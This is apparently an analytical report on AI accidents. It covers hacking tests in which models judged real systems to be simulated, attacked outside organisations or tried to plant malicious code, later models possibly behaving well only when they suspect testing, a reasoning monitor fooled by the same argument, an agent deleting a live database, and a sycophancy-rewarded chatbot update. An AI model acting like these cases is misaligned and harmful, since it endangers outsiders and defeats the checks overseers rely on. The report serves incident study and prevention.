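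The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction, so this is good evidence of bias, though the researchers decided which arguments counted as invalid.

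A set of 100 simulated scenarios tested whether the problem was limited to one exercise. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of two later Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But in Anthropic's reconstruction of its own case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and the two later models about 30%. Because the rates vary so much between simulations, they are a poor guide to how often a model would act this way in practice.

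It is also uncertain whether the later models are better aligned. They said much more often that AISI might be testing their conduct, and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 said this in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might be more careful with systems it took to be real, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over how much credit to give improved training. Anthropic gives it more credit and has some experimental support, having found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI's researchers do not rule this out, but say they can't confidently separate better alignment from greater awareness of being tested.

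### Both readings and the remedies they suggest

Nobody at Anthropic, Irregular, Meta or AISI intended to harm an outsider, so these were accidents or near misses, and at least some were also cases of misalignment. The more useful disagreement is over whether better test environments would be enough to prevent such incidents.

Limits on network access would have been enough to protect these victims. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. AISI could have blocked connections to everything except the tools its models needed. These limits work regardless of why a model misbehaves, and organisations already know how to apply them.

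But isolation protects outsiders only during tests. In ordinary use, a model often needs internet access to do its job, and misconfigurations will happen there too. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to conduct a cyberattack. That is plausible, but Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how serious the problem was in hacking exercises.

The misalignment can also weaken the safeguards around a model. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after a run to look for dangerous conduct. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same bad argument removes both the model's restraint and the check on its conduct. Monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour.

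Anthropic now asks outside testers to isolate their environments by default, verify the isolation before every test, confirm that the exercise has a solution and monitor runs live. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but a statement that the model has no access becomes false and may lead it to treat real systems as simulated.

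### Official responses and outside review

The first official responses in the United States were requests for information. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking about their security practices, and Representative Greg Casar wanted both companies' chief executives to testify. These early steps did not establish that either company was liable. According to The Record, the disclosures also led policymakers to question when companies must report such events and how well they contain their models.

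AISI, the British government's AI testing body, ran one of the tests. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings with each other while investigating, so their conclusions about that case are not fully independent. AISI's mistakes would also look smaller if the model was mainly at fault, while Anthropic has a reason to blame the set-up because that would make its product look safer. But both have published evidence against themselves. AISI is giving METR its records for an independent review. For its own four incidents, Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine records from outside the period in which they occurred and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

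## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these cases, the organisation or its supplier had a safeguard that could have prevented the harm, but it did not apply when the harm occurred. Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, stopped putting two people in each test car a few months before the crash. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, let customers undo deletions they made on its website, but not those made by a program.

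The table compares twelve cases. Where it marks an incentive as "possible", the incentive is plausible but nobody has shown that it affected the outcome.

| Case | Immediate fault | Latent condition | Test missing or ignored | Incentive | People harmed | Who detected it | Time to detection | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Software failed to predict a pedestrian's path while the operator looked away | One operator per car; limits on hard braking | Track tests; checks of operator video | More miles, smoother rides | One pedestrian, killed | The operator | Immediate | Strong on events, weaker on motives |
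| Epic sepsis model | Missed two-thirds of cases | Training data that reflected billing and clinicians' actions | Local validation | Pressure on hospitals over sepsis care (possible) | Patients, possibly | University researchers | About three years | Strong on accuracy, weak on harm |
| TruDi | Allegedly showed instruments in the wrong place | Unknown | Unknown | Marketing (alleged) | At least 10 patients, allegedly | Journalists, from reports to the regulator | Up to four years | Weak |
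| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training rewarded flattery | User approval guided both training and testing | No sycophancy test; experts' doubts overruled | User approval | Users; severe harm disputed | Users | About three days | Strong on cause, weak on severe harm |
| Grok, July 2025 | Update restored old instructions | Prompt reviews did not cover that code | Existing tests, probably not run | Engagement (possible) | People it abused | Users and xAI | Hours | Moderate; mostly xAI's account |
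| PocketOS | Agent deleted the live database | Token with excessive access | Check of the token's permissions | Quick set-up (possible) | Car rental firms and their customers | The founder | Within 10 minutes | Strong on events, weak on the agent's reasons |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Agent reportedly deleted a live system | Excessive permissions | A second person's approval | Target for AI use (possible) | Users of one cloud service | Not public | Not public | Disputed |
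| Amazon, March 2026 | Engineer followed wrong AI advice | Outdated wiki page | Check of the advice | Target for AI use (possible) | Shoppers | Not public | Not public | Disputed |
| Deloitte | AI tool invented references | Use of AI that looked merely clerical | Opening each source | Saving time (possible) | Australian government | An academic | Under two months | Strong |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | AI tool invented citations | Rules that nobody enforced | Citation check | Saving time (possible) | The court and other parties | A rival law firm | Within nine days | Strong, except on why the checks failed |
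| Anthropic's tests | Models attacked real organisations | Test network open to the internet by mistake | Check that the network was sealed | None shown | Several organisations | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Three to seven months | Strong on events, disputed on cause |
| AISI's test | Model tried to plant malicious code | Open internet access, approved when models were weaker | Live monitoring | None commercial | None known; outsiders targeted | AISI's security team | Three days | Strong on events, disputed on cause |

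People took ten minutes to notice the harm at PocketOS and about three years to notice it with the sepsis model. The delay depended more on how visible the harm was than on how serious it was. A missing database stops work immediately, but a missed case of sepsis looks like ordinary illness.

Most of the people harmed had not chosen the AI system, and many did not know about it. In one small example, according to Crane, the payment system was still billing PocketOS's newest customers after he restored the old backup, although their accounts no longer existed in the database.

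### Would one change have prevented the harm?

For eight of the twelve cases, one change would probably have prevented the harm, and the organisation responsible could have known about it and afforded it beforehand:

- Uber: a second person in the car, as ATG had until the previous autumn.
- GPT-4o: a sycophancy test that could block a release. A competitor had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.
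- Grok: running xAI's existing tests on the code that changed the bot's instructions.
- PocketOS: a 48-hour delay on deletions by programs, which Railway already applied on its website.
- Amazon, December: a second person's approval for changes to live systems, which Amazon required afterwards.
- Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell: one named person opening every source.
- Anthropic: trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment.

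Having a test for a problem is not always enough to prevent it. In April 2025, OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block releases. A sycophancy test used the same way might not have stopped the update.

An organisation can also mistakenly believe it has a test for a particular failure. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had "evals", or tests, for this. The only such tests Abdelwahab describes are for Railway's own AI agent, and PocketOS was using another company's agent.

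The answer is less clear for the other four cases. A silent trial would have exposed the sepsis model's weakness, but a small hospital might lack the staff to run one. Patients would also have benefited only if the hospital then acted on the results. AISI could have blocked everything except the tools its models needed, but would have lost some of the realism it wanted. In Amazon's March outage, a warning on the old wiki page might have helped, if the AI tool had passed it on. There is no answer for TruDi, because nobody has established which part of the system failed, if any did.

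After an accident, the missing check looks obvious, but beforehand it was one of many possible checks. If each of 200 checks took an engineer a day, doing them all would take most of a working year. This is a reasonable defence for Railway, which would have had to imagine an agent finding a stray token, but a poor one for ATG, which had already decided that two people were worth paying for, and for Sullivan & Cromwell, which already had a written rule.

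When an accident has many causes, an organisation has many chances to prevent it. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, calling the Uber crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". ATG could probably have prevented the death just by reviewing more of its operators' video. The NTSB found that ATG was able to do this but rarely did.

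### Which failures better models would cure

Better software addresses some of these faults. ATG's revised program no longer discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, Epic's second model ranks patients more accurately, and newer language models appear to invent fewer citations.

PocketOS is a mixed case. A more careful model might have asked before deleting anything. Crane expected people to tell him to use a better model, and replied that he had been using the best one the industry sold, but models have improved since April 2026. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person who notices one usually stops and asks for help. Training might improve that too. Even with a better model, though, the token would have had too much access, and one bad decision in a million tasks could have deleted the data.

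Making Grok more capable would have done little to help, because the fault was in its instructions. A model that followed them more faithfully might have behaved even worse. Similarly, if OpenAI had trained a more capable model on the same mix of rewards as GPT-4o, it would probably have learned to flatter more convincingly.

Greater hacking ability may even have increased the danger in the hacking tests, since a weaker model might not have managed to reach outsiders. Reliability can also add risk, because people check a tool less when it seldom makes mistakes. Whether a "better" model is safer therefore depends on what has improved. In the tests, more respect for other people's property would have helped.

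### Causal analysis of agent incidents

"Human error" is a common official explanation for an accident, and often a true one, but it seldom explains enough to prevent the next accident. Aviation investigators use a classification with four levels, which run from a pilot's unsafe act, through its preconditions and poor supervision, up to the influence of the organisation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this kind of analysis to AI agents. They look for three kinds of cause:

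- System factors are choices made in building the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools).
- Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use: the task, the tools and the information available.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does with these. It may fail to observe something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly.

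Ezell and colleagues use the last category to form hypotheses, which an investigator then checks against records of the agent's inputs and actions, documents about the system, and details of the tools it used. Using it does not require assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

Amazon attributed its December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". In this scheme, the misconfiguration is a contextual factor because it gave the agent excessive access to a tool, though this classification leaves several questions open.

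Amazon said that its agent, Kiro, normally "requests authorization before taking any action", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Either someone had turned this step off, or the engineer approved the deletion, or the request did not make clear what Kiro would do. Each possibility needs a different fix, and restricting the engineer's permissions would address none of them.

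It is also unclear why Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system. If it did not identify the system as one that customers were using, clearer labels on live systems might help. If it did and still chose deletion, Amazon would need to change Kiro's training or forbid such deletions. Records of the agent's reasoning could help show which explanation is right, although Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. Amazon says it reviews such events through its Correction of Error process, but it has not published the review of this one.

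None of the method's three categories clearly covers pressure inside the organisation, such as Amazon's target for AI use or its job cuts, although the aviation scheme includes such influences. An investigator who used only the newer method could explain Kiro's access and its decision without asking why engineers were letting it work unsupervised.

Investigating an incident also depends on someone keeping the records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Investigators may therefore have little to examine if an incident comes to light after several months.

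### Do incentives cause accidents?

It is easy to find an incentive behind almost any accident. If nine in ten organisations that use AI were under pressure to work fast, about nine in ten accidents would happen at such organisations even if the pressure had no effect. A stricter test is whether an incentive led someone to remove or override a particular safeguard.

Two of the cases pass this test fairly clearly. ATG told investigators that using one operator per car let it run more cars, and OpenAI has said it overrode its expert testers because users liked the update. The Amazon cases do not pass, because nobody has connected the company's target to the decision to use Kiro or to trust the wiki advice. For TruDi, the evidence is an allegation in a lawsuit.

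The hacking tests count against the stronger claim that accidents need a commercial motive. AISI has no product to sell, and nobody gained from Anthropic's misunderstanding with its contractor. If any goal counted as an incentive, including a wish by AISI for realistic results, no case could disprove the claim.

Better evidence would come from changing an incentive and seeing whether accidents became rarer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites such a study from another industry, which found that injuries at US mines fell after the law required operators to include their safety records in financial filings. This is good evidence that incentives can affect safety, though injuries at a mine are easier to count than the effects of a chatbot.

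### What companies tell investors about AI risks

Allmendinger and colleagues examined what companies disclose about AI. US law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to file disclosures of "material" risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. A company can be liable for misleading statements in these filings, so they are more informative than a press release.

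The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and found close agreement with a human coder on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event. The researchers then checked whether those filings had mentioned that type of risk:

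- In 845 cases (44.5%), the company disclosed it both before and after the incident.
- In 99 cases (5.2%), it disclosed the risk only afterwards.
- In 7 cases (0.4%), it had disclosed the risk but then dropped it.
- In 950 cases (50.0%), it did neither.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, false information and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

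This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Companies that list many risks will match more incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By luck alone, 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms would have had advance disclosure, compared with the actual 62% and 1%.

The 50% figure is less firm, because it depends on how closely a filing has to match an incident. If a mention of any AI harm had counted as disclosure, only 26% of incidents would have lacked it. The share of incidents without disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though it barely changed for social system harms.

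These results fit the view that companies pay attention to harms that may cost them money. A customer can sue over a faulty product, but it is harder for anyone to sue over a less informed public. Even when companies disclosed the risk of AI failures, they usually described the damage to themselves. The relevant passages named only the company as harmed in 245 of 383 such incidents.

But the researchers could see only disclosures, so they do not know what each incident cost the company. Disclosing a risk also does not prevent incidents. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly because it had already warned investors about accidents involving its driver-assistance features. The study therefore cannot show that incentives caused any accident, or that companies with fuller disclosures were more careful.

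The study also leaves out most of the organisations in the table, which are private firms or public bodies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Amazon, which was included, had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. The researchers suggest that one incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company. If so, an outage that affects thousands of shoppers may put little financial pressure on Amazon.

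### Whether liability and reputation already discipline firms

Some people would read the 67% figure more hopefully and conclude that further rules may add little. Most of the accidents in the table are system failures, which companies recognise as a financial risk more often than any other class of harm. If accidents bring lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers, firms already have good reason to prevent them.

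Several cases support this view. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis about 14 months after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Railway changed its deletion process within days of Crane's post. The mine study may be the best evidence because it measured injuries and not just promises, but the law required those operators to publish their records.

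Evidence from share prices is less consistent. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found that five US financial firms lost an average of 21% of their share value soon after AI incidents, relative to what market movements would predict. However, an average of five firms can depend heavily on one of them, since four losses of 5% and one of 85% would also average 21%.

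Research on cyber incidents gives reason not to assume that investors reliably punish companies for such incidents or for AI accidents. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* covers incidents from 2012 to 2022 and reports no statistically significant loss across the market. The losses found in earlier studies disappeared once the researchers corrected for unusual volatility around the incidents and for shares that moved together. Individual companies may still have suffered, and cyberattacks differ from AI accidents.

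The larger weakness is that this kind of discipline requires someone to notice the harm and trace it to the company. PocketOS could do both within minutes, and Crane could threaten to take his business elsewhere. A patient whose sepsis alarm never sounded could not notice the harm or trace it to Epic. Such a patient was also not Epic's customer, and Elaine Herzberg had no dealings with Uber when its car killed her, so neither had any business to withdraw.

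Protecting its reputation can also give a company a reason to hide or deny a problem. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses to AI incidents that the media reported, and found denial and avoidance common enough to need their own category. They argue that denial delays the information courts and regulators need to act. They did not measure whether any kind of response reduced harm.

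However, a company may strengthen its safeguards even while denying that AI caused an incident. Amazon insisted that AI had not caused its December interruption, but in the same statement announced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Roytburg reports that in March, while Amazon was disputing the role of AI in its shopping outages, a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. The pressure on Amazon evidently improved its safeguards but did little to help other companies learn from the incidents.

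### How the choice of cases affects the comparison

These cases are useful because they are well documented, but for the same reason they are not a fair sample of AI accidents. Most became public because of a death, a lawsuit, an angry customer or a journalist. The other reported AWS incident, which Amazon disputes, went unnoticed outside the company because it did not affect a customer-facing service, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

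The table probably makes organisations in general look worse at detecting faults than they are, because those that catch their own mistakes early seldom publicise them. But it also omits accidents that nobody has noticed yet, so the typical time to detection may be longer than it appears.

How openly an organisation reports its mistakes also affects the comparison. OpenAI and Sullivan & Cromwell explained in some detail what they had done wrong, which gives critics more material than they have on a company that publishes nothing.

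Eight of the twelve cases had a known and affordable remedy, but such remedies are probably less common among AI accidents in general. Investigators can write a clear account of an accident when it has a clear cause, such as an open network or an unchecked citation. Accidents with more complicated causes may never get such an account.

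## What incident records show and what they miss

Public databases offer a broader sample of AI accidents than a few well-documented cases. For their study of company filings, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three of these databases, dating from January 2016 to early September 2026. Most entries began with a news story, and the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. The records are therefore useful for learning how AI systems fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often failures happen.

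### Four public sources

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post. Human editors then decide whether it fits the database's definition of an incident, and group reports of the same event under one number. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, so the database partly reflects the interests of a fairly small group.

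The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to classify clusters of news articles, supplied by a service called Event Registry, as incidents, hazards or neither. The models also write a reason for each decision. For example, they labelled a story about possible AI espionage and cyberattacks a hazard because it reported "no actual harm". Another entry, from September 2026, concerns a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand in a simulation.

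AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also has editors and accepts submissions from the public. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), its definition covers a sudden event that has become public and "causes or potentially causes harm". The definition therefore includes some events that the OECD would call hazards.

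The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify entries in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and other features, but collects no incidents of its own. MIT considers the models' agreement with experts comparable to the agreement between two experts. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested eight models against expert reviewers. Better classification would make the tracker more consistent, but it cannot add incidents that nobody submitted to the database.

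The databases' totals differ widely. The AI Incident Database had assigned about 1,800 incident numbers by the end of October 2026, while the OECD monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September. Allmendinger and colleagues combined records from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. After they removed hazards, repeats and events already in the other two databases, the OECD monitor contributed 6,129 incidents to their total. The other two together contributed 2,872.

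### How one event becomes several

Reports to the FDA about the TruDi surgical navigation system describe injuries to at least 10 people, but the AI Incident Database has entries only for the two patients who sued. MIT's tracker uses that database, so it also has two. The OECD monitor groups articles, not patients, so it would probably count Reuters' investigation of all these injuries as a single incident.

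The OECD monitor can also count the same event more than once. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles published further apart may end up in separate entries. When floodwater swept away an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, news outlets covered it at once and again when the company announced a recall. The monitor could record this as two incidents, while the AI Incident Database has one.

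Human editors also face awkward choices about what to count as one incident. The AI Incident Database recorded one incident when Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, but two when a pair of delivery robots crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. Each choice is reasonable, since the bans had a common cause and the robots belonged to different companies. But in the database's totals, one broken bus shelter counts as much as all the wrongful bans together. Sidhu and colleagues list the counting of repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems.

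Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect by searching two databases for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after removing repeats and general stories | 1 | 3 |

The number of matching entries in the OECD monitor grew almost tenfold, but the cleaned-up figures rose only from one case to three, which is too few to establish a trend. The 12 entries in the AI Incident Database were also a mixture, with six individual cases, three safety tests and three general accounts. One of those accounts drew on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Largely because of such accounts, the researchers' software estimated that the 12 entries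 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

### What never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that an incident must meet before it appears in a public database:

1. The harm is detectable.
2. Someone recognises that an AI system failed.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
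6. The report fits the database's definition.

An incident must pass all six stages to enter the database, so the losses at each stage multiply. Suppose a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each stage, while an unfair credit decision has a 50% chance. About 53% of such crashes would reach the database (0.9⁶), but only 1.6% of the credit decisions would (0.5⁶). The database would then contain 34 times as many crashes as credit decisions even if the two were equally common.

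These percentages are invented, but the direction of the bias is fairly clear. A chatbot that shocks an American user may be in the news the same day. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never get news coverage, and the people it harms may not know that software made the decision. A missed case of sepsis can drop out of the record at the first stage.

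Companies do not detect every incident in their own systems either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries record routinely.

### Deliberate harm and accidents in the records

About half of the incidents in MIT's tracker are labelled "intentional". The largest category of harm is harm by malicious actors, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems. TechRound reports a similar result from the website Cybernews, which found that 179 of the AI Incident Database's 346 cases from 2025 involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

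In the merged data of Allmendinger and colleagues, 43% of incidents fall under malicious actors and misuse and 13% under AI system safety. These shares don't show how common misuse is relative to accidents, because accidents also appear in other categories, such as false information, discrimination and privacy. For example, a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person has caused an accident, but it may be recorded under false information.

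MIT's label does not exactly match the definition of an accident. MIT records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, and separately whether the cause was intentional. A model that knowingly attacks an outsider could therefore count as an intentional cause even though no person wanted the attack. The incidents without the "intentional" label may also include some where the intent is unclear, so they may not all be accidents.

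Reporting habits probably also distort the split between accidental and deliberate harm. Fraud victims often know they were cheated, and police or banks may publicise the fraud to warn others, whereas many accidents are known only to a company that would prefer not to discuss them. But many fraud victims never realise that a voice or video was artificial, or are too embarrassed to report it. The databases therefore support little beyond the conclusion that both kinds of harm are common among publicised incidents.

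### The 148 incidents added in May–July 2026

The AI Incident Database's roundup for these three months sorts its 148 new entries into ten groups. Fraud (27), political influence operations (25) and sexual-image abuse (12) account for 64 entries, or 43% of the total. Errors in formal records such as court filings (19) and failures of robots, vehicles and other physical systems (18) account for 37, or 25%.

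The roundup lists nearly twice as many cases of deliberate harm as accidents for that spring and summer. Atherton, the editor who wrote it, warns against concluding that deliberate harm was that much more common, because the groups partly reflect what he researched and processed during the period. For example, reports of fake media around an election in Kosovo made him curious about earlier cases there, so he worked backwards through the local coverage.

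Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 influence operations. Without the Kosovo entries, fraud, influence operations and sexual-image abuse would make up 49 of 133 entries, or 37%. One editor's decision to follow up a story raised their combined share by six percentage points. The decision improved the database, because the international press had largely ignored these cases, but it made the count less useful as a sample.

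The dates are another obstacle, because only about 56 of the 148 incidents have a recorded date in May, June or July 2026. The others include a TruDi operation from May 2023 and a few incidents from 2020 or 2021. Several important cases from late July are missing because Atherton processed them after the cut-off.

The groups also don't separate accidents from misuse. The one for influence operations includes two cases in which chatbots misidentified genuine images or video from a war, apparently by accident. Judging by their titles, six of the 11 entries on AI agents and cybersecurity involve attackers or fraudsters. The other five look like accidents or near misses, including the Meta agent whose advice exposed data and OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face during a test.

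The largest category can change from one quarter to the next. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) reports that the database added 179 entries from August to October 2026, and that the largest category was AI agents acting on outside systems without authorisation. The companies' disclosures in July and August may explain much of this. Mills is not a very careful source, though, and confuses the deletion of PocketOS's database with the UK AI Security Institute's test.

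A year earlier, from August to October 2025, the database had added 101 entries, according to Atherton's roundup for that quarter. The increase from 101 to 179 could reflect more harm, more AI use, more press attention or more time spent editing the database. The OECD notes that incidents in its monitor have fallen as a share of all AI news. That could mean that AI is becoming safer, or only that newspapers are publishing more stories about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices.

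### Mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report makes the incident record depend less on journalists. Of the four sets of rules that matter most, the two American safety systems for cars and medical devices are much broader than the newer laws written for AI.

| Rules | Who must report | What they report | Deadline | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US automated-vehicle crash reports | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes with the system on, or on within the previous 30 seconds | Five days if serious; monthly for lesser crashes of driverless cars | Most of the data, with some details withheld |
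| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers and importers also report dangerous malfunctions | Usually 30 days for manufacturers and 10 working days for hospitals | A searchable database |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | For high-risk systems, 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish reports |
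| California's law for frontier developers | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No duty to publish reports |

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), introduced its crash-reporting order in 2021, three years after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The table describes the June 2025 version. The order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which need a human to watch the road. A driverless car company has to report minor collisions that two human drivers might settle without calling anyone.

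The FDA's rules also predate modern AI. They have produced a large public record, but its gaps make the TruDi reports hard to interpret. The FDA encourages individual surgeons to report but does not require them to.

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. The one for the most powerful general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The other covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for most of these systems, and Mills reports that the obligations took effect then. But in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing them, in most cases to as late as December 2027. Mills does not mention this proposal, so the report is not enough to establish that the duty already applies.

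The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. The reporting duty for high-risk systems would also leave out most known incidents, because MIT's tracker classes only 26% of them as involving such systems. Mengesha and colleagues find no requirement for authorities to combine the reports or share them publicly, so the public will learn less than the authorities do.

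California's law has been in force since January 2026 and is narrower still. Most of its reporting triggers require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Under the law's wording, Anthropic probably did not have to report the July 2026 intrusions during its tests, because they injured nobody and the models mainly misled or attacked outsiders rather than Anthropic. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 uses the same definition.

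As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. The deletion of PocketOS's database and Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations would probably have triggered none of these duties. Requiring reports of every AI error would be unworkable, because a busy office might produce several in a morning. A duty to report serious losses of data or money would be more practical and would cover many of the accidents that companies now keep private.

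### Crashes per million miles

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use during which the harm could have happened. Exposure is usually measured in miles for cars, operations for surgical tools and conversations for chatbots. The May–July batch contains seven incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis and three involving Zoox's. If Waymo had driven 50 times as far as Zoox (an invented figure), Zoox would have had about 21 times as many incidents per mile.

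Waymo's driverless mileage has grown very fast. The company announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, in posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. The second 100 million took less than eight months, after the first had taken years. Crashes would have become much more frequent even if the cars were no more dangerous per mile.

In a 2024 comparison by Waymo's researchers, the company's cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was about 80% lower, but it was based on only about four crashes in 7.1 million miles. A later comparison by the company covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths. This is good evidence that the cars were safer than average human drivers on the streets where they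 operated, though it has several weaknesses.

The first problem is that the human figure comes from police records, and many drivers never call the police. US government researchers have estimated that about a third of injury crashes go unrecorded. Waymo's researchers raised the human rate by a factor of about 1.5 to allow for this. Without this adjustment, the human rate in the first study would still have been about three times Waymo's, so underreporting could shrink Waymo's advantage but probably not remove it.

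Matching the driving itself is harder. Waymo chooses where it operates and can withdraw its cars in bad weather, when people still drive. But its cars also spend a lot of time in dense city traffic, where minor crashes are more common, which would make the comparison unfair to Waymo. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. A robotaxi could be safer than that average and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver in a new car, who may be the fairer comparison for someone deciding whether to take a taxi.

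The evidence is also becoming outdated, because almost three-quarters of Waymo's first 200 million miles came after the second comparison ended. Both comparisons left out freeways, where Waymo has since begun carrying passengers and where its cars have entered closed lanes and construction zones. A low injury rate on city streets is weak evidence of how safely the cars handle a construction zone at 65 mph.

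Deaths are too rare to show firmly whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 200 million miles of human driving would involve about 2.4 deaths on average. Self-driving cars with the same death rate would still have about a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death. The national rate also includes fast rural roads, where crashes kill more people. The expected number of deaths on city streets would be lower, so a record without any would be even weaker evidence that the cars are safer.

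Few other AI systems have figures this good. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine OpenAI's statistics with estimates of web traffic and several assumptions. They estimated that US users had about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. By these estimates, the number of conversations that went badly rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

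The falling share suggests that safeguards improved, although the number of people who received a bad response rose. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT and had similar users. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their figures, they found only a 58.6% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

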